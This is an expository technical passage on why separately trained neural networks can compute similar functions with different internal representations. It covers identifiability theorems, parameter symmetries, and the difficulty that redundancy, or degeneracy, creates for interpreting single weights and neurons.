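Nielsen and colleagues review a theorem about networks that calculate each label's logit as a weighted sum of the activity in the last hidden layer, with separate weights for each label. Under a mild condition, if two such networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, one network's last-layer activity is a linear transformation of the other's. They also proved that this relationship can fail completely when the probabilities are only nearly the same.

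For example, two networks could each have two neurons in their last hidden layer and classify pictures into four labels. Network A places cats, dogs, trucks and ships at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° on a circle, and network B swaps dogs and trucks. In both, each label's weights point toward its own pictures. If the right label has a logit of 10, the two labels a quarter turn away have 0 and the opposite label has −10, so both networks give the right label a probability of 99.99%. The KL divergence between their predictions is about 0.0005. Yet no linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other, because cats are opposite trucks in network A and opposite dogs in network B. The networks give the wrong labels different probabilities, but these are so small that the loss hardly depends on them.

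Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in two ResNet-18 classifiers with only two final neurons each. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one, and between automobiles and horses in the other. The classifiers had nearly equal losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but quite different predictions, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The extreme case, nearly equal predictions with unrelated activity, comes from their construction rather than from trained networks. Two final neurons are far fewer than normal. On an artificial task, wider networks had more similar final activity across 20 seeds, and the similarity varied less between pairs.

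Two networks that compute exactly the same function can still differ in the activity of their earlier layers. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies this in networks with one hidden layer, using tables of similarity like those in CKA. Adding a neuron with an outgoing weight of zero changes the table without changing the output. Extra neurons can also be duplicates or form groups that cancel each other. In wide enough networks with max(0, z), the possible range of similarity between a network's table and a given reference table is the same whatever function the network computes. A network's table can therefore be made to resemble that of a network computing an entirely different function.

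Choosing the equivalent setting with the smallest sum of squared weights removes most of this freedom. That setting has no useless neurons, and each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. Theiss and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the table is then the same at every width. Weight decay favors such settings, which may be one reason real networks resemble each other more than their functions require.

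### Reading single weights and neurons

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's algorithms from its weights and activity. If two good networks can perform the same computation in different places, a weight's position can't determine its meaning. A weight's value is also an unreliable guide to what the weight does, because the exact symmetries change the value without changing the network's function.

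Studying neurons one at a time can also be misleading. Suppose a neuron in a modular-addition network receives the sum cos A + cos B, where A and B are the inputs' angles. With modulus 12, it receives 0.5 for both 10 + 3 = 1 and 2 + 3 = 5. A second neuron that receives sin A + sin B gets 0.13 for the first and 1.87 for the second, so the two neurons together distinguish the sums. In a layer of 1,024 neurons, hundreds may share one frequency, and all of them encode a position on the same disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the disc by studying such groups as a whole.

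An interpretation of one network may not carry over to a network trained from another seed. Both might add by means of circles, for example, even if only one uses frequency 17. Single weights generally can't be interpreted on their own. Super weights are a partial exception, since deleting one shows that the model depends on it. But finding out what it does required tracing its effects through many later layers.

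### Redundancy as an obstacle

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that redundancy, which it calls degeneracy, is a central reason networks are hard to interpret. Many weights, or combinations of weights, play no part in the computation, so their values obscure the structure of the rest.

For example, suppose that one neuron is always exactly half as active as another on the training data. If a neuron in the next layer gives them weights u₁ and u₂, the weights affect its input only through the sum u₁ + 2u₂. The weights (3, 0), (1, 1) and (−7, 5) therefore all have the same effect on that data. Someone comparing three networks with these weights would wrongly conclude that the first neuron drives the output in two of them and suppresses it in the third.

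The paper identifies three sources of such freedom:

- The activities of neurons in a layer are linearly dependent, as in this example.
- The rates at which the output changes with those neurons' activities are linearly dependent.
- Several neurons that use max(0, z) are active on exactly the same inputs, so that they act together like a linear layer.

It also proposes counting the weights that matter using an effective parameter count, equal to twice the learning coefficient. The coefficient is calculated from the average squared difference between the outputs of the altered and original networks instead of from the loss, so that a network with the same loss but a different function doesn't count as equivalent.

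The number of weights that matter depends on how large a change in the outputs one tolerates. If changing a weight by w changes the outputs by 0.0001w² + w⁴ on this measure, the second term dominates at tolerances well above 10⁻⁸, and the weight counts as half a parameter. Well below 10⁻⁸, the first term dominates and the weight counts as a whole parameter. The paper suggests that for networks trained from different seeds, the tolerance could be about as large as the variation between seeds, in which case the count would depend partly on that variation.

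The paper proposes describing each layer's activity in new coordinates, called the interaction basis, so that linear dependence among activities or among rates of change no longer affects the description. It gives some evidence that a network's parts interact more sparsely in this basis, which would make them easier to follow. The method addresses only the first two of the three sources of redundancy.

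Later results support this explanation of the problem more clearly than they support any general solution. In modular addition, replacing hundreds of neurons with two coordinates revealed the structure shared by separately trained networks. But earlier work had already shown that the neurons should be grouped by frequency, and nobody has a comparable guide for most of what a language model does.

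Measures of redundancy also don't always agree. Manning-Coe and colleagues found no relation between the learning coefficient of their modular-addition networks and the share of weights they could delete. A network may therefore have many free directions and still need most of its individual weights, because a free direction usually combines several weights, while pruning removes them one at a time.
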